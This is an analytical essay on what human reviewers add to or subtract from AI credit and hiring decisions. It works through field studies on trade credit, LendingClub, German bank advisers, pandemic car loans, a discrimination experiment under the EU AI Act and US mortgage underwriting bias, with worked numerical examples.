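Unlike the loan specialists, the nurse's analyst had something to add to the AI's estimate. The nurse's estimated risk of default was 9%, just above the bank's 8% cut-off. An analyst who sees that number can reasonably think a settled debt is enough to change the decision, though it probably wouldn't be at 14%. An analyst who sees only "recommended decline" cannot tell these situations apart, so the display that helped the specialists might make this analyst's decisions worse.

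Balakrishnan and colleagues studied people who sometimes have information that an algorithm lacks. They found that people tend to give the algorithm the same weight whether or not their own information is valuable. People therefore follow it too closely when they know something important, and not closely enough when they don't. In three experiments on predicting demand, telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem.

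Lenders could easily try this. The nurse's file could include a note that the estimate accounts for the court judgment but not whether the debt was settled. The analyst would then know what to ask about, and the note would not favor either decision.

### A reviewer who wants to approve

All these displays rely on the reviewer wanting to make the right decision. The microloan evaluators were not selling loans, and Dreyfuss and Hoong paid their specialists for accuracy and left the study of conflicting incentives to future research. A reviewer with a sales target could use the same display to find excuses for approving loans, since contradictory reasons always include at least one in the applicant's favour.

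In the earlier invented example, the algorithm's reasons conflicted in 60 cases. Suppose it recommended approving 30 of these and rejecting the other 30, and was wrong about 18 in each group. A neutral reviewer who overrides all 60 gains the lender $36,000 at the same costs as before. A reviewer on commission notices the same contradictions but overrides only the rejections, which adds 18 good loans and 12 bad ones and loses the lender $42,000.

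Giving officers reasons for a rejection would be even more dangerous at a bank like the European one where officers kept changing applicants' figures until the system approved them. An officer who learns that high liabilities caused the rejection knows which figure to change. Hiding the exact score might discourage this a little, because the officer would not know how close the applicant was to passing.

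A reviewer may also prefer not to see the reasons for an AI's recommendation. In an experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans. When their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations, which could have shown that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. They avoided explanations less when the demographic details were hidden. A bank that relies on explanations should therefore probably show them automatically, because a reviewer with something to gain may never ask for them.

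Requiring loan officers to act only when they disagree with an algorithm could be more effective than explaining its recommendation to them. *Does FinTech reduce human biases?* (2025) examines a Chinese company that lends against people's cars. The company first gave its loan officers a credit score as advice, and later let an algorithm decide unless an officer overrode it. After the second change, the gap between how much local and non-local borrowers could borrow against a car's value shrank substantially. The gap in defaults did not grow, and officers made only modest adjustments. But an officer on commission could still use the override, and Chen and colleagues found that conflicts of interest reduced what officers added to an AI's recommendations.

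The lender could instead show the algorithm's recommendation and its reasons to a risk manager who does not earn a commission, and leave the loan officer to gather information about the applicant. Lu's summary describes a field experiment on purchasing at a Chinese environmental technology firm. When buyers received AI recommendations, they relied on them too much, worked less hard and raised costs. When only their managers saw the recommendations, the buyers worked harder. The researchers warn that employees with the wrong incentives may put their extra effort into persuading the manager, and a loan officer on commission would have good reason to do so.

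## Four field tests of what human review adds to an AI's output

The microloan experiments changed what reviewers saw. A lender can also change how far reviewers may depart from the AI's output, and a company that scores business customers tried this with 428 of its clients. That test and three other field studies suggest that the benefit of human review depends heavily on what the reviewer knows that the AI doesn't.

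### A slider for suppliers

A wholesaler that delivers $50,000 of coats to a shop and gives it 45 days to pay has in effect made a loan, known as trade credit. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studies suppliers that lend this way. These loans carry no interest, so the supplier's main decision is how much each customer may owe.

The suppliers belonged to Credit2B, a platform that collects payment records from its members. A neural network uses these records and other data to estimate whether a customer will pay on time, and gives them a score from 0 to 100. To recommend a credit line, the platform works out how much a customer of that size could owe with a perfect score, then reduces that amount according to the actual score.

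Many suppliers restricted how far their credit staff could depart from this recommendation, and staff usually needed the platform's credit report to get a loan approved. On 30 November 2018 the platform gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider, set at the recommended amount, which they could move towards "conservative" or "aggressive". Moving the slider changed the amount in the report, so staff could use their own judgment and still have the report they needed for approval. The instructions were to move it if they had private information about the customer. Neither group knew it was part of an experiment.

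The platform did not save the slider's movements. Costello and colleagues therefore compared what each customer actually owed with the recommended line:

**deviation = |amount lent − recommended amount| / recommended amount**

Even before the experiment, suppliers in both groups deviated from the AI's recommendations by about 51% on average. The deviation then grew by 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider than among those without, or by 13 points when the researchers compared loans to the same customer in the same month. The experiment therefore compares more human discretion with less, and provides little evidence of how an AI would perform alone.

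Total lending barely changed. The suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. Deviations below the recommendation grew by about 8 points and those above it by about 49. Cuts can't exceed 100% but increases can, which may explain part of the difference. Overall, these suppliers shifted credit from customers with the best scores to those with lower ones.

The share of credit that became overdue in the following month fell by 13 points more in the slider group, even though lending more to customers with worse scores should normally lead to more late payments. The customers' credit scores from Experian, a separate credit bureau, also rose by 2.8 points more on a 100-point scale. Experian doesn't use the platform's lending data, so the larger credit lines did not raise its scores automatically.

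The average hides large differences between types of customer:

| Customers | Change in share overdue, in points | Change in Experian score |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13 | +2.8 |
| Private companies without social media accounts | −18 | +3.9 |
| Private companies with social media accounts | −5 (could be chance) | +1.0 (could be chance) |
| Companies listed on a stock exchange | −1 (could be chance) | +0.4 (could be chance) |
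| Companies with many suppliers | +25 (weak evidence) | −0.8 (could be chance) |

Discretion helped with the companies that an AI can find the least information about. The benefit disappeared if the company had a Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account, although economists have usually assumed that every small private company benefits from a lender who knows it personally. Costello and colleagues take this as a sign that AI models now use much more than financial statements, and that personal knowledge matters for fewer borrowers than before.

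Comments in the platform's files give examples of that knowledge. In one, a supplier passed on a rumour that a customer had lost its largest client. In another, a supplier quoted an employee of a customer so short of cash that it sometimes asked staff to wait before cashing their paychecks. The employee promised that the supplier would eventually be paid, because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start. Suppliers left comments on 18% of the loans with large deviations and 6% of those with small ones.

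The employee's promise suggests another explanation for the results. A company that can't pay everyone will first pay the suppliers it needs or likes. A supplier that raises a customer's credit line may therefore be paid sooner without having judged the customer any better. This is unlikely to be the only explanation, because Experian scores also rose, and paying one supplier ahead of the others would not make a customer look safer overall.

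### Late payers who place large orders

Where customers had many suppliers to choose from, the slider seems to have made late payment worse. But suppliers with the slider also received more orders. Costello and colleagues report the extra increase as 68%, but this is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale and means that orders nearly doubled. The margin of error runs from an increase of about 4% to one of over 270%, so the increase itself is more credible than its size. The order data also combine all of a supplier's customers, so they can't show whether the late payers were the ones who bought more.

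A supplier can sensibly take risks that would be foolish for a bank. Suppose goods that sell for $10,000 cost the supplier $6,000. The supplier makes $4,000 if the customer pays and loses $6,000 if the customer never does, so the sale is worth making if the risk of default is below 40%. For the invented bank from earlier sections, the limit is about 17%. An AI trained only to predict late payment doesn't account for the profit on the goods, but a person can.

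However, an employee who wanted to meet a sales target would make the same adjustment. The researchers could not see how the suppliers paid their staff, so they could not tell whether the adjustments were good business or an agency problem.

The experiment covers only two months of results, and the researchers did not preregister the customer groups they compared. They chose the groups from earlier theories of lending. A machine-learning search for the customers whose loans the slider changed most also picked out private companies with little social media and several suppliers. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

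### Random checks at LendingClub

The suppliers knew things that the platform did not. Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) argue in *Second Opinions*, a poster for the machine-learning conference ICML, that reviewers can add something even when they see the same information as the AI. They used 2007–2020 loan data from LendingClub, a US platform that matches borrowers with investors and sets interest rates by algorithm. LendingClub's staff verified some applications after the algorithm had assessed them, including some that did not need another look but were chosen at random.

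Random selection matters because reviewers normally get the doubtful cases, which default more often no matter how good the review is. Woo and colleagues compared verified and unverified borrowers whose recorded credit profiles were identical. If chance alone determined which of these borrowers were verified, any difference in their interest rates comes from the review. The verified borrowers paid significantly higher rates.

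Reviewers can raise the average interest rate without knowing which borrowers are riskier. Suppose the algorithm gives 100 borrowers the same rate of 12%, and 14 of them will default. One reviewer adds 0.6 points to everybody's rate. Another adds 3 points for 20 borrowers and nothing for the other 80. The average is 12.6% in both cases. But if 6 of the 20 default, compared with 8 of the 80, the second reviewer has found a group with three times the risk. Woo and colleagues found that the human adjustments predicted default even after accounting for the rate that the AI had assigned.

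The higher rate might itself have caused those defaults by making the loan harder to repay. On a three-year loan of $10,000, going from 12% to 15% raises the monthly payment from about $332 to $347. An extra $15 a month would hardly triple anyone's risk, but it could make a few struggling borrowers default.

To separate the two explanations, Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding as an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the interest rate for reasons unrelated to the individual borrower. They estimated how much the disruption moved rates, then checked whether higher rates from this source were followed by more defaults, as they should be if high rates cause default. They conclude that the human adjustments mostly picked out borrowers who were already riskier.

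This answer assumes that the funding disruption affected defaults only through interest rates. A platform short of money may also attract different borrowers or become choosier about whom it lends to, and the estimated effect of interest rates would then include the effects of those changes.

I have a more basic doubt about the selection. LendingClub also verified applications that did need another look, presumably because something about them seemed odd. If any of these remain in the comparison, the verified borrowers were riskier from the start in ways their recorded profiles do not show, which alone could produce both higher rates and more defaults.

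The reviewers may also have had information that the AI lacked. Verifying an application usually means asking for documents. A reviewer who learns from a payslip that half of a borrower's income is overtime knows something that the borrower's credit profile doesn't show. If so, the reviewers had better facts, whereas Woo and colleagues believe they processed the same facts differently.

### When caution raises the price

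Woo and colleagues think caution caused part of the rise in rates. In their model, the reviewer sets a rate to minimise losses, and charging too little costs more than charging too much. As a simplified example, suppose a reviewer thinks the right rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 14%. If both mistakes cost the same, the best choice is 12%. If charging a point too little costs three times as much as charging a point too much, the best choice is 13%. The borrower then pays more because the reviewer is unsure, even though the reviewer has found nothing wrong.

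Reviewers may have been cautious because they wanted to avoid blame or were unsure how far to trust the AI. The investors who supplied the money could not easily have noticed either motive. According to *Reintermediation in FinTech*, such platforms set the rates and screen the applicants, while investors do almost no analysis of their own and agree to fund over 98% of the loans offered.

For borrowers who would have repaid anyway, review only added to the cost of the loan. In the example above, the extra 3 points cost about $520 over three years, which a borrower with the same profile would not have paid without a review.

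### Bankers with the final say over investment advice

A person can also affect whether anyone acts on an AI's output. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in other people's personal loans. An AI predicted whether each borrower would default, and 27 experienced bankers made the final decision on whether to advise customers to invest.

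Each banker assessed ten past loans using seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan. They made a recommendation, saw the AI's estimate of the risk, which was based on the same seven facts, and could then change their recommendation. The researchers picked two of each banker's recommendations at random, one from before the banker saw the AI's estimate and one from after, and paid €10 for each correct one.

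The bankers' final advice matched the AI's in 70% of cases and was 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. In every 100 cases, the bankers overrode the AI about 30 times. Because each recommendation was either right or wrong, the accuracy gap implies that they were right in roughly 13 or 14 of those cases and wrong in 16 or 17, which is about as accurate as tossing a coin.

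Yang and colleagues conclude that involving a banker did not compromise the quality of the advice, but they studied only 27 bankers, so the reported figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2.

The researchers then showed advice on ten of the loans to customers at two of the bank's branches. Each customer had €100 per loan to invest or keep, and a lottery decided who received a real payout. The researchers told some customers that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. They gave a third group the same advice as the second but mentioned only the banker.

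Among the 130 customers analyzed, those who knew that a banker had worked with the AI were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice than those who thought it came from the AI alone. For the four loans on which the two versions of the advice were identical, the rates of following it were 79% and 68%. The effect was about 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer ones, though the effect for safer loans could be due to chance.

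Customers did not seem to believe that a banker made the advice more accurate. Those told only about the banker followed it about as often as those told about both the banker and the AI, so the combination had no special appeal. In an online follow-up experiment, 87 people received identical advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time, whoever gave it. They still followed it 7 percentage points more often when a banker was involved, even though they had expected bankers alone to be right less than 70% of the time. Among people who felt unsure about their choices, part of the effect came from what Yang and colleagues call emotional trust, a feeling of comfort in relying on the adviser.

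In the branches this comfort helped customers, because both versions of the advice were right about seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues estimate that payoffs were about 45% higher when a banker was involved, though their estimate uses logarithms, which give a lot of weight to avoiding very large losses. If the advice were bad, the same comfort would hurt customers. Suppose 15 more customers in every 100 follow a recommendation because a banker's name is on it. If the recommendation is right 70% of the time, 10 or 11 of them gain and 4 or 5 lose, but at 40%, 6 gain and 9 lose.

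The customers also got better advice than a single banker might give. For each loan, the researchers gave them the bankers' most common advice, which removes individual mistakes, but told them it came from one banker.

If the same reassurance works for refusals, it creates a problem for the laws that treat a human decision as a safeguard. An applicant who hears that an employee confirmed the refusal may be less inclined to dispute it, even if the employee added nothing.

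### Car loans in the pandemic

An AI that learned from past loans may do badly when conditions change, and a person might notice the change sooner. Khoei (2025) tested this in *When Models Fail*, using US car loans from 2018 to 2022. Lenders that sell bundles of car loans to the public as securities must publish data on each loan, including whether software or a person approved it.

Analysts usually get the harder applications here too, so a direct comparison would be unfair to them. Khoei looked instead for credit scores at which the chance of an automated decision suddenly jumps. At Nissan's finance company it jumps by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's it jumps by 20 points at 660 and by 24 points at 700. Borrowers with scores of 719 and 721 are almost alike, but software is more likely to have handled the second one's loan. Khoei then estimated the effect of automation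 roughly as follows:

**effect = difference in default rate across the cut-off / difference in share automated across the cut-off**

If crossing the cut-off raises the share of automated loans by 10 percentage points and the default rate by 0.5 points, then automation raises the default rate by 5 points among the loans it affects.

Before the pandemic, Khoei found no significant difference between software and people. This fits the random assignment of car loans described earlier, in which the machine's advantage was small among safe borrowers. After the pandemic began, automated loans near the cut-offs did worse than human ones:

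| Time since the loan | Extra default risk of automated loans | Average default rate near the cut-offs, whole period |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.6 points (weak evidence) | 0.3% |
| 24 months | 9.1 points | 1.4% |
| 36 months | 14.3 points | 2.7% |

These effect sizes are hard to take literally. The extra risk at 36 months is over five times the average default rate. The estimates cover only borrowers for whom the cut-off decided who handled the loan, who may have been unusually risky. But dividing by a small jump in automation also magnifies any error, and the range of uncertainty at 36 months runs from about 2.5 to 26 percentage points.

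Defaults did not rise sharply either. Before the pandemic, 3.5% of loans just above the cut-offs and 4.8% of those just below defaulted within 36 months. The average for the whole period was only 2.7%, so later loans must have defaulted less often than earlier ones. The automated loans did worse only relative to the human-reviewed ones, at a time when government relief was helping many borrowers keep up their payments.

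### Better judgment or smaller loans

The underwriters apparently lent less against the value of each car than the software did. Khoei believes they realised relief payments had inflated credit scores, and that they expected layoffs in the worst-hit industries. This is plausible, but the data contain only the loan terms, not the underwriters' reasoning.

Smaller loans are easier to repay, so defaults can fall even if the underwriter cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones. Automated loans also seem to have carried higher interest rates after the pandemic began, which may have caused some of their defaults. The data leave out rejected applications, so they cannot show how many people a frightened underwriter turned away. Given that defaults fell, the lenders may have lost some good customers through that caution.

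Khoei also compared whole companies. At lenders that automated everything, the 36-month default rate rose by 2.6 points relative to lenders that used both software and people. The difference was largest among borrowers with low credit scores. But the fully automated lenders started with a default rate of 2.2%, and the others with 8.3%. If relief had halved defaults everywhere, the rate would have fallen by 1.1 points at the automated lenders and by about 4.2 at the others. The automated lenders would then look about 3 points worse by comparison, even if their software had not got any worse. Khoei compares borrowers with similar incomes and credit scores, which should remove part of this problem but perhaps not all of it.

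Lenders that used both software and human underwriters moved only 2.6% of their loans from software to people, even though people seemed so useful in a crisis. Khoei suggests that existing staff were already busy and that new underwriters take a long time to train. The gap between automated and human loans narrowed in the following years, probably because lenders updated their models with new data.

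Khoei uses the term *model risk* for the danger that a model will be used in conditions missing from its training data, and sees human underwriters as insurance against it. This insurance is expensive because a lender has to employ enough trained people in ordinary years to have them in a bad one. A lender can also stop lending. Khoei cites research by Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz showing that online small-business lenders cut back or halted lending in March 2020, when their models became unreliable. That protects the lender but leaves borrowers without credit when many of them need it most.

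### What the reviewers knew and stood to gain

The four groups of reviewers differed in both information and motives:

| Reviewers | What they knew beyond the AI's data | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' credit staff | Conversations, rumours and experience with the customer | More sales for their employer; their own pay is unknown |
| LendingClub's staff | Possibly documents from the verification | Unknown; investors bore the losses |
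| Savings bank advisers | Nothing about the borrower | €10 for a correct recommendation |
| Car-loan underwriters | Current news, and sometimes answers from the dealer | Unknown |

The savings bank advisers had the cleanest incentives and nothing to add, and their overrides were no better than guesses. The suppliers' staff had mixed motives but knew their customers, and they improved on the AI where it had little data. Paying reviewers for accuracy is therefore not enough if they see only what the AI has already seen. (LendingClub would be an exception if its staff really had no extra information.)

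Useful knowledge does not protect against pressure to sell, either. The slider reduced late payments from companies with little public data, but seems to have increased them where suppliers competed for the customer. Results for the loan officers in Zhejiang were similarly mixed. Soft information may have improved their decisions, but they did worse with borrowers from their own province. A supplier could leave the slider unrestricted for customers with little public data and ask for a second signature where competitors are bidding.

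The studies also measure different things. The savings bank experiment counted both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, because the researchers knew how every loan had ended. The others looked mainly at late payments or defaults, and cautious reviewers do better on those measures.

### A trial in commercial banking

A larger trial may provide better evidence. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) describes a registered experiment with 200 loan officers and about 5,000 applications. The researchers planned to train an AI assistant on the bank's past loans and give it to officers whose staff numbers end in an odd digit. Fifty officers would get one version, fifty would get another, and the remaining hundred would work without it.

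The researchers plan to record each officer's own assessment, the AI's assessment and the final action. They could then use loan outcomes to estimate how often officers correct a bad recommendation or override a good one, at least among approved applicants. The officers were due to use the assistant from September 2025 to 30 September 2026, and the trial runs until September 2027. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, gives no results.

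The trial may be too small to show much about defaults. If the applications are spread evenly, the fifty officers with each version will handle about 1,250. If they approve 60% of these and 4% of the approved borrowers default, there will be 30 defaults. Even if the other version produced only 20, the difference could be due to chance. The main outcomes are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans, which could again favour the more cautious officers.

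## Discrimination when people oversee AI in lending and hiring

A lender's reviewers could raise its profits and still refuse applicants from one group more readily than equally good applicants from another. Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to reduce risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to face discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether oversight helps prevent discrimination in a study of 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) found that a discriminatory AI influenced the professionals' choices, and that they still followed their own preferences when the AI was fair.

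### A loan game with two kinds of AI

The researchers first needed applicants whose behaviour they knew. In February 2023 they asked 528 members of the public what they would do with a loan of 100 points that grew to 300. Each person could return between 0 and 300 points, and on average they chose to return 108. For the hiring half of the experiment, the same people added up as many sums as they could in five minutes.

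The researchers then trained models to predict who would be among the top 30% in each task. The discriminatory AI, which they also call "generic", used age, education, income, a score from a short interview questionnaire, gender and nationality. It favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The fair AI used the same facts without gender and nationality. Leaving them out reduced the lending model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. (Experts at a later workshop questioned whether leaving out a characteristic makes a model fair. Income, for instance, can partly stand in for gender.)

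The 705 bankers and 706 human-resources staff each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair AI and a third had a discriminatory one. The AI graded each applicant's characteristics from "−−" to "++" and gave an overall grade. The researchers told people which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They paid each banker €4.30 for every 100 points that one of the banker's chosen applicants had repaid.

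Before anyone chose, the researchers measured preferences. Each professional rated the importance of every characteristic from 0 to 3 and named the type of applicant they favoured:

**preference = importance × direction**

For gender, a preference for women counted as +1 and a preference for men as −1, so someone who preferred men and cared a lot about gender scored −3. Only 17% said gender was irrelevant, and only 10% said nationality was.

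### What the professionals did

Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, the professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Tossing a coin would have given 50%. They followed the fair AI and the discriminatory one equally often. This cost them money:

| | Lending: points repaid | Hiring: correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 109 | 59 |
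| People with the fair AI | 107 | 60 |
| The fair AI's own picks | 115 | 61 |
| People with the discriminatory AI | 110 | 60 |
| The discriminatory AI's own picks | 120 | 65 |

These results may overstate how well the AIs did, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test them on. But the professionals without AI did no better than chance.

Paying reviewers for accuracy, which earlier sections treated as a remedy for sales pressure, would have produced more discrimination in this experiment. As the table shows, the discriminatory AI gave the most profitable advice, partly because gender and nationality helped it to predict behaviour. A banker who cared only about repayment should therefore have followed it.

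Without AI, the professionals favoured women, choosing them over otherwise similar men about 54% of the time. The fair AI removed this preference, so the gender bias that Gaudeul and colleagues say it reduced was mostly a bias against men. The discriminatory AI shifted choices towards men, and male professionals who used it ended up favouring men. People mostly ignored the AI's advice, but the original preference was only about four percentage points, so a small number of changed decisions could reverse it.

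The results for nationality were different. Without AI, people were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country. The discriminatory AI made both Germans and Italians less likely to choose Italian applicants. The change was larger among the Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias without AI. The fair AI left the Germans' bias against Italians unchanged, so removing nationality from a model doesn't remove the bias of reviewers who still see it in the file.

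The results don't show how much the discriminatory AI affected lending alone, because the researchers combined bankers and hiring staff when they estimated how each AI changed discrimination. Bankers without AI showed no detectable bias by gender or nationality, but there were only 225 of them, so the researchers could easily have missed a bias of a few points. These bankers also paid more attention to income than the hiring staff did. Bankers said they relied on the AI less than hiring staff did, and they rated it less fair and less accurate.

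### Whether a fair AI can sharpen prejudice

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested a theory by the economist T. A. Khan that accurate, unbiased advice can make discrimination worse. Suppose a banker will give up as much as 20 points to lend to a man instead of a woman. The woman would repay 130 points and the man 115. Without advice, the banker might estimate 140 and 110 and choose the woman, because choosing the man would mean giving up 30 points. With accurate estimates from an AI, the banker learns that the difference is only 15 points and chooses the man.

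The experiment showed no sign of this. People's stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one. But Khan's argument depends on people using the AI's estimates, and these professionals barely used them, so the theory could still hold where reviewers trust their system more.

### The reasons people gave

The researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and later held workshops with some of them. The volunteers suggested several reasons why a reviewer might accept discriminatory advice, though the group was too small to show how common an attitude is.

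Some reviewers put their employer first. When asked about a discriminatory recommendation, one participant answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Others said it depended on company policy and they would follow instructions from above even if these might be biased. Unlike loan officers on commission, who put their own interests ahead of the bank's, these reviewers might favor the bank over applicants.

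Many participants also doubted that the AI could consider how an applicant's characteristics affect one another, and believed they could do this better themselves. The models could combine characteristics in complicated ways, but the explanation tool contributed to participants' doubts by showing a separate grade for each characteristic, as if the AI had simply added them up.

One Italian participant in finance explained that she assumed working conditions and wages were slightly better in Germany, so a German applicant might have a better-paid job. But the files in the experiment already listed income. A reviewer can thus count nationality against someone while believing they are assessing that person's finances.

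Participants were confident that they could judge what they called soft qualities, especially from an interview. They wanted more context, such as whether an applicant was married, and wanted to learn how their decisions had turned out. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper on the same experiment, attributes the results to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This explanation fits the low rate of agreement and the money participants lost. But the discriminatory AI still changed whom they chose, so reviewers can distrust a system in general and still adopt some of its bias.

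People's self-reports were not much help either. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. Despite the warning, people with the discriminatory AI gave it fairness ratings as high as those the others gave the fair one. The hiring staff leaned towards men in their stated preferences but towards women in their actual choices.

### What American mortgage records show

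American mortgage lenders have long used a system similar to the experiment's fair AI. Government-backed software checks an application and recommends whether to accept it, without using the applicant's race, ethnicity or neighbourhood. An underwriter then makes the final decision. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) examined nearly 9 million such applications from 2018 and 2019 in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, using confidential data that lenders must report to the government.

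They separate the recommendation from the decision like this:

**recommendation = g(X, u)**

**lender's decision = h(X\*, u, w, r) + e**

X stands for the facts in the researchers' data, such as the credit score, and u for facts available only to the software and the lender, such as savings. X\* is X after the lender has verified it, w is anything else the lender considers, r is race or ethnicity, and e is human error. The software's formula does not include r. The lender is discriminating if changing r alone would change its decision.

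Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants, a gap of about 9 percentage points before rounding. The software's recommendations alone would have produced a gap of about the same size, because Black applicants had lower credit scores and larger debts on average. But lenders did not always follow the software, so its recommendations explain only part of the gap in refusals. If lenders refused 57% of the applicants the software advised against and 5% of those it recommended, regardless of the applicant's race, a 9-point gap in recommendations would produce a gap in refusals of 9 × (0.57 − 0.05), or about 4.7 points.

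Those invented rates roughly match what Bhutta and colleagues found when they compared applicants with the same recommendation, and then applicants who were alike in other ways too:

| Applicants compared | Black–White gap, in points | Hispanic–White gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 | 3.1 |
| Same recommendation | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Same recommendation and similar credit score, debts, loan, income, location and lender | 2.0 | 1.0 |

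For Black applicants, the recommendation therefore accounts for a little over half of the gap. The other recorded facts account for a further 2.3 points, largely because many lenders set stricter standards than the software does. Setting these standards is also at the lender's discretion, but a lender can apply them to everyone. By this method, differences in treatment could explain at most the remaining 2 points, or about 20 of the 180 refusals among 1,000 Black applicants. In the early 1990s, an influential study with similarly detailed data found an unexplained gap of about 8 points.

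The unexplained refusals came from overrides in both directions. Lenders were more likely to refuse minority applicants the software had recommended and to approve White applicants it had not.

### How much of the remainder is bias

Bhutta and colleagues think even the 2 points overstate the discrimination. Their best evidence is that the software was 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than White applicants who looked the same in the researchers' data. The software has no information about race, so this gap must come from other facts, perhaps smaller savings, and underwriters could have responded to the same facts. This explanation works less well for Hispanic and Asian applicants. The software recommended them at almost the same rate as similar White applicants, but lenders still refused them 1 to 1.4 points more often.

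The researchers also compared the 100 largest lenders. They called a lender strict if it refused White applicants more often than other lenders did for similar applications. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained gaps for minorities, while the most lenient had gaps close to zero. One possible explanation is that strict lenders required more of everybody, for example larger savings, and minority applicants had less saved. Loans from stricter lenders also went bad less often, which suggests that their standards had a purpose.

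But a lender that refuses more people at its own discretion also has more chances to use that discretion unequally. So the link with strictness does not rule out some prejudice, and the researchers claim only that unrecorded risks explain part of the gap. At least ten of the 100 lenders had an unexplained gap of 4 points or more for some minority group, which is a good reason to examine those lenders individually.

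Applicants can also be treated unfairly before their applications reach the underwriter. Lenders often attributed the extra refusals to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. In surveys, minority borrowers reported worse service. An employee who gives one applicant less help with the paperwork can cause a refusal that looks justified to the underwriter, much as the front-desk advisers at German banks influence the information the software receives. Bhutta and colleagues cite research showing that minority applicants were more likely to complete an application and get a loan when they had a minority loan officer.

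### Why the experiment and the records differ

The mortgage records are comparable only to the fair-AI half of the experiment, because the American software cannot use race. The records therefore do not show whether underwriters would have stopped a system that did. The experiment is the better evidence on that question, even though its choices were artificial.

American lenders also have strong reasons to avoid discrimination. Discrimination in mortgage lending has been illegal since 1968, and lenders must report each applicant's race, the software's recommendation, their own decision and the reason for any refusal. Bhutta and colleagues warn that overt discrimination could return if enforcement weakened. The professionals in the experiment answered anonymously and faced no such enforcement. Ignoring the discriminatory AI's advice cost a banker about 43 cents on average.

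The experiment may have encouraged people to use gender and nationality. The researchers asked everyone which gender and nationality they preferred, showed them their answers, and then presented pairs of applicants who mostly differed in one or the other. A banker could reasonably have concluded that these were acceptable criteria. In ordinary work, the same person might pay less attention to them, or at least be more reluctant to admit a preference.

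The two studies also measure bias on different scales. In the experiment, people chose between two applicants whose grades were close. Most mortgage applications are easier to decide. Suppose one application in ten is a close call, and underwriters refuse 54% of one group's close calls and 46% of the other's, with no gap in the remaining applications. The gap is 8 points among close calls but 0.8 points among all applications. A small overall gap can therefore hide a considerable bias in the cases where human judgment matters most, which are also the ones many banks send to an analyst.

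Finally, the experimenters knew everything the professionals knew about each applicant, and how much even the rejected applicants would have repaid. The mortgage researchers knew neither. Legitimate reasons they could not see might account for some of their unexplained gap, and their controls could hide unfair treatment that had already affected the figures. Their definition of discrimination also leaves out rules that apply to everyone but exclude more minority applicants without good reason. Strict standards might be an example, since the government takes on most of the credit risk of these loans.

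### What a reviewer cannot see in one file

A reviewer who looks at one application can notice a wrong income or a settled debt, but cannot see whether they would have accepted the same explanation from another applicant. Suppose the system recommends declining 100 applicants from each of two groups with similar risks, and an analyst approves 30 from the first group and 20 from the second. Each approval has a plausible explanation, and each refusal follows the recommendation. A manager who reads the files one by one may find nothing wrong, although the analyst declined ten more people in the second group than in the first.

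Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that reviewers explain their overrides and that someone check those overrides for bias. In this example, the check would cover the 50 approvals, all of which might be sensible. It would miss the harm, which is among the 80 refusals in the second group, where the analyst agreed with the system and so had no override to explain.

An honest analyst could not discover the pattern from experience either. If a lender refuses 16% of applications from one group and 18% of equally good applications from another, it needs about 5,500 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An analyst who reviews two applications a day would need more than twenty years to see that many, though a large lender might receive enough in a few months.

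The lender therefore has to check its decisions in aggregate. Using Bhutta and colleagues' method, it can compare the system's recommendations across groups, then the final decisions across groups for applicants with the same recommendation, and then for those who also have similar recorded finances. This separates problems with the model from problems with the reviewers. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly want organisations to test the decisions made after human review, as well as the AI, and to show reviewers data on their own biases. The EDPS includes audits after the decision among the stages at which human judgment can help. To compare groups, however, the lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to, so removing this information from its records to appear neutral makes the check impossible.

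Default rates are a poor test of whether a lender holds two groups to the same standard. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. In one group, it approves 90 people with a 2% risk and 10 with a 9% risk, so 2.7% default on average. In the other, it approves 50 of each kind, and 5.5% default. The lender seems to have been easier on the second group, although it applied the same limit to both.

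Comparing refusals is more informative, but a gap may still have an explanation that is not in the data. The lender also cannot tell from the totals which ten applicants the analyst should have approved. To find them, it would have to reopen the second group's refusals and compare them with the first group's approvals.
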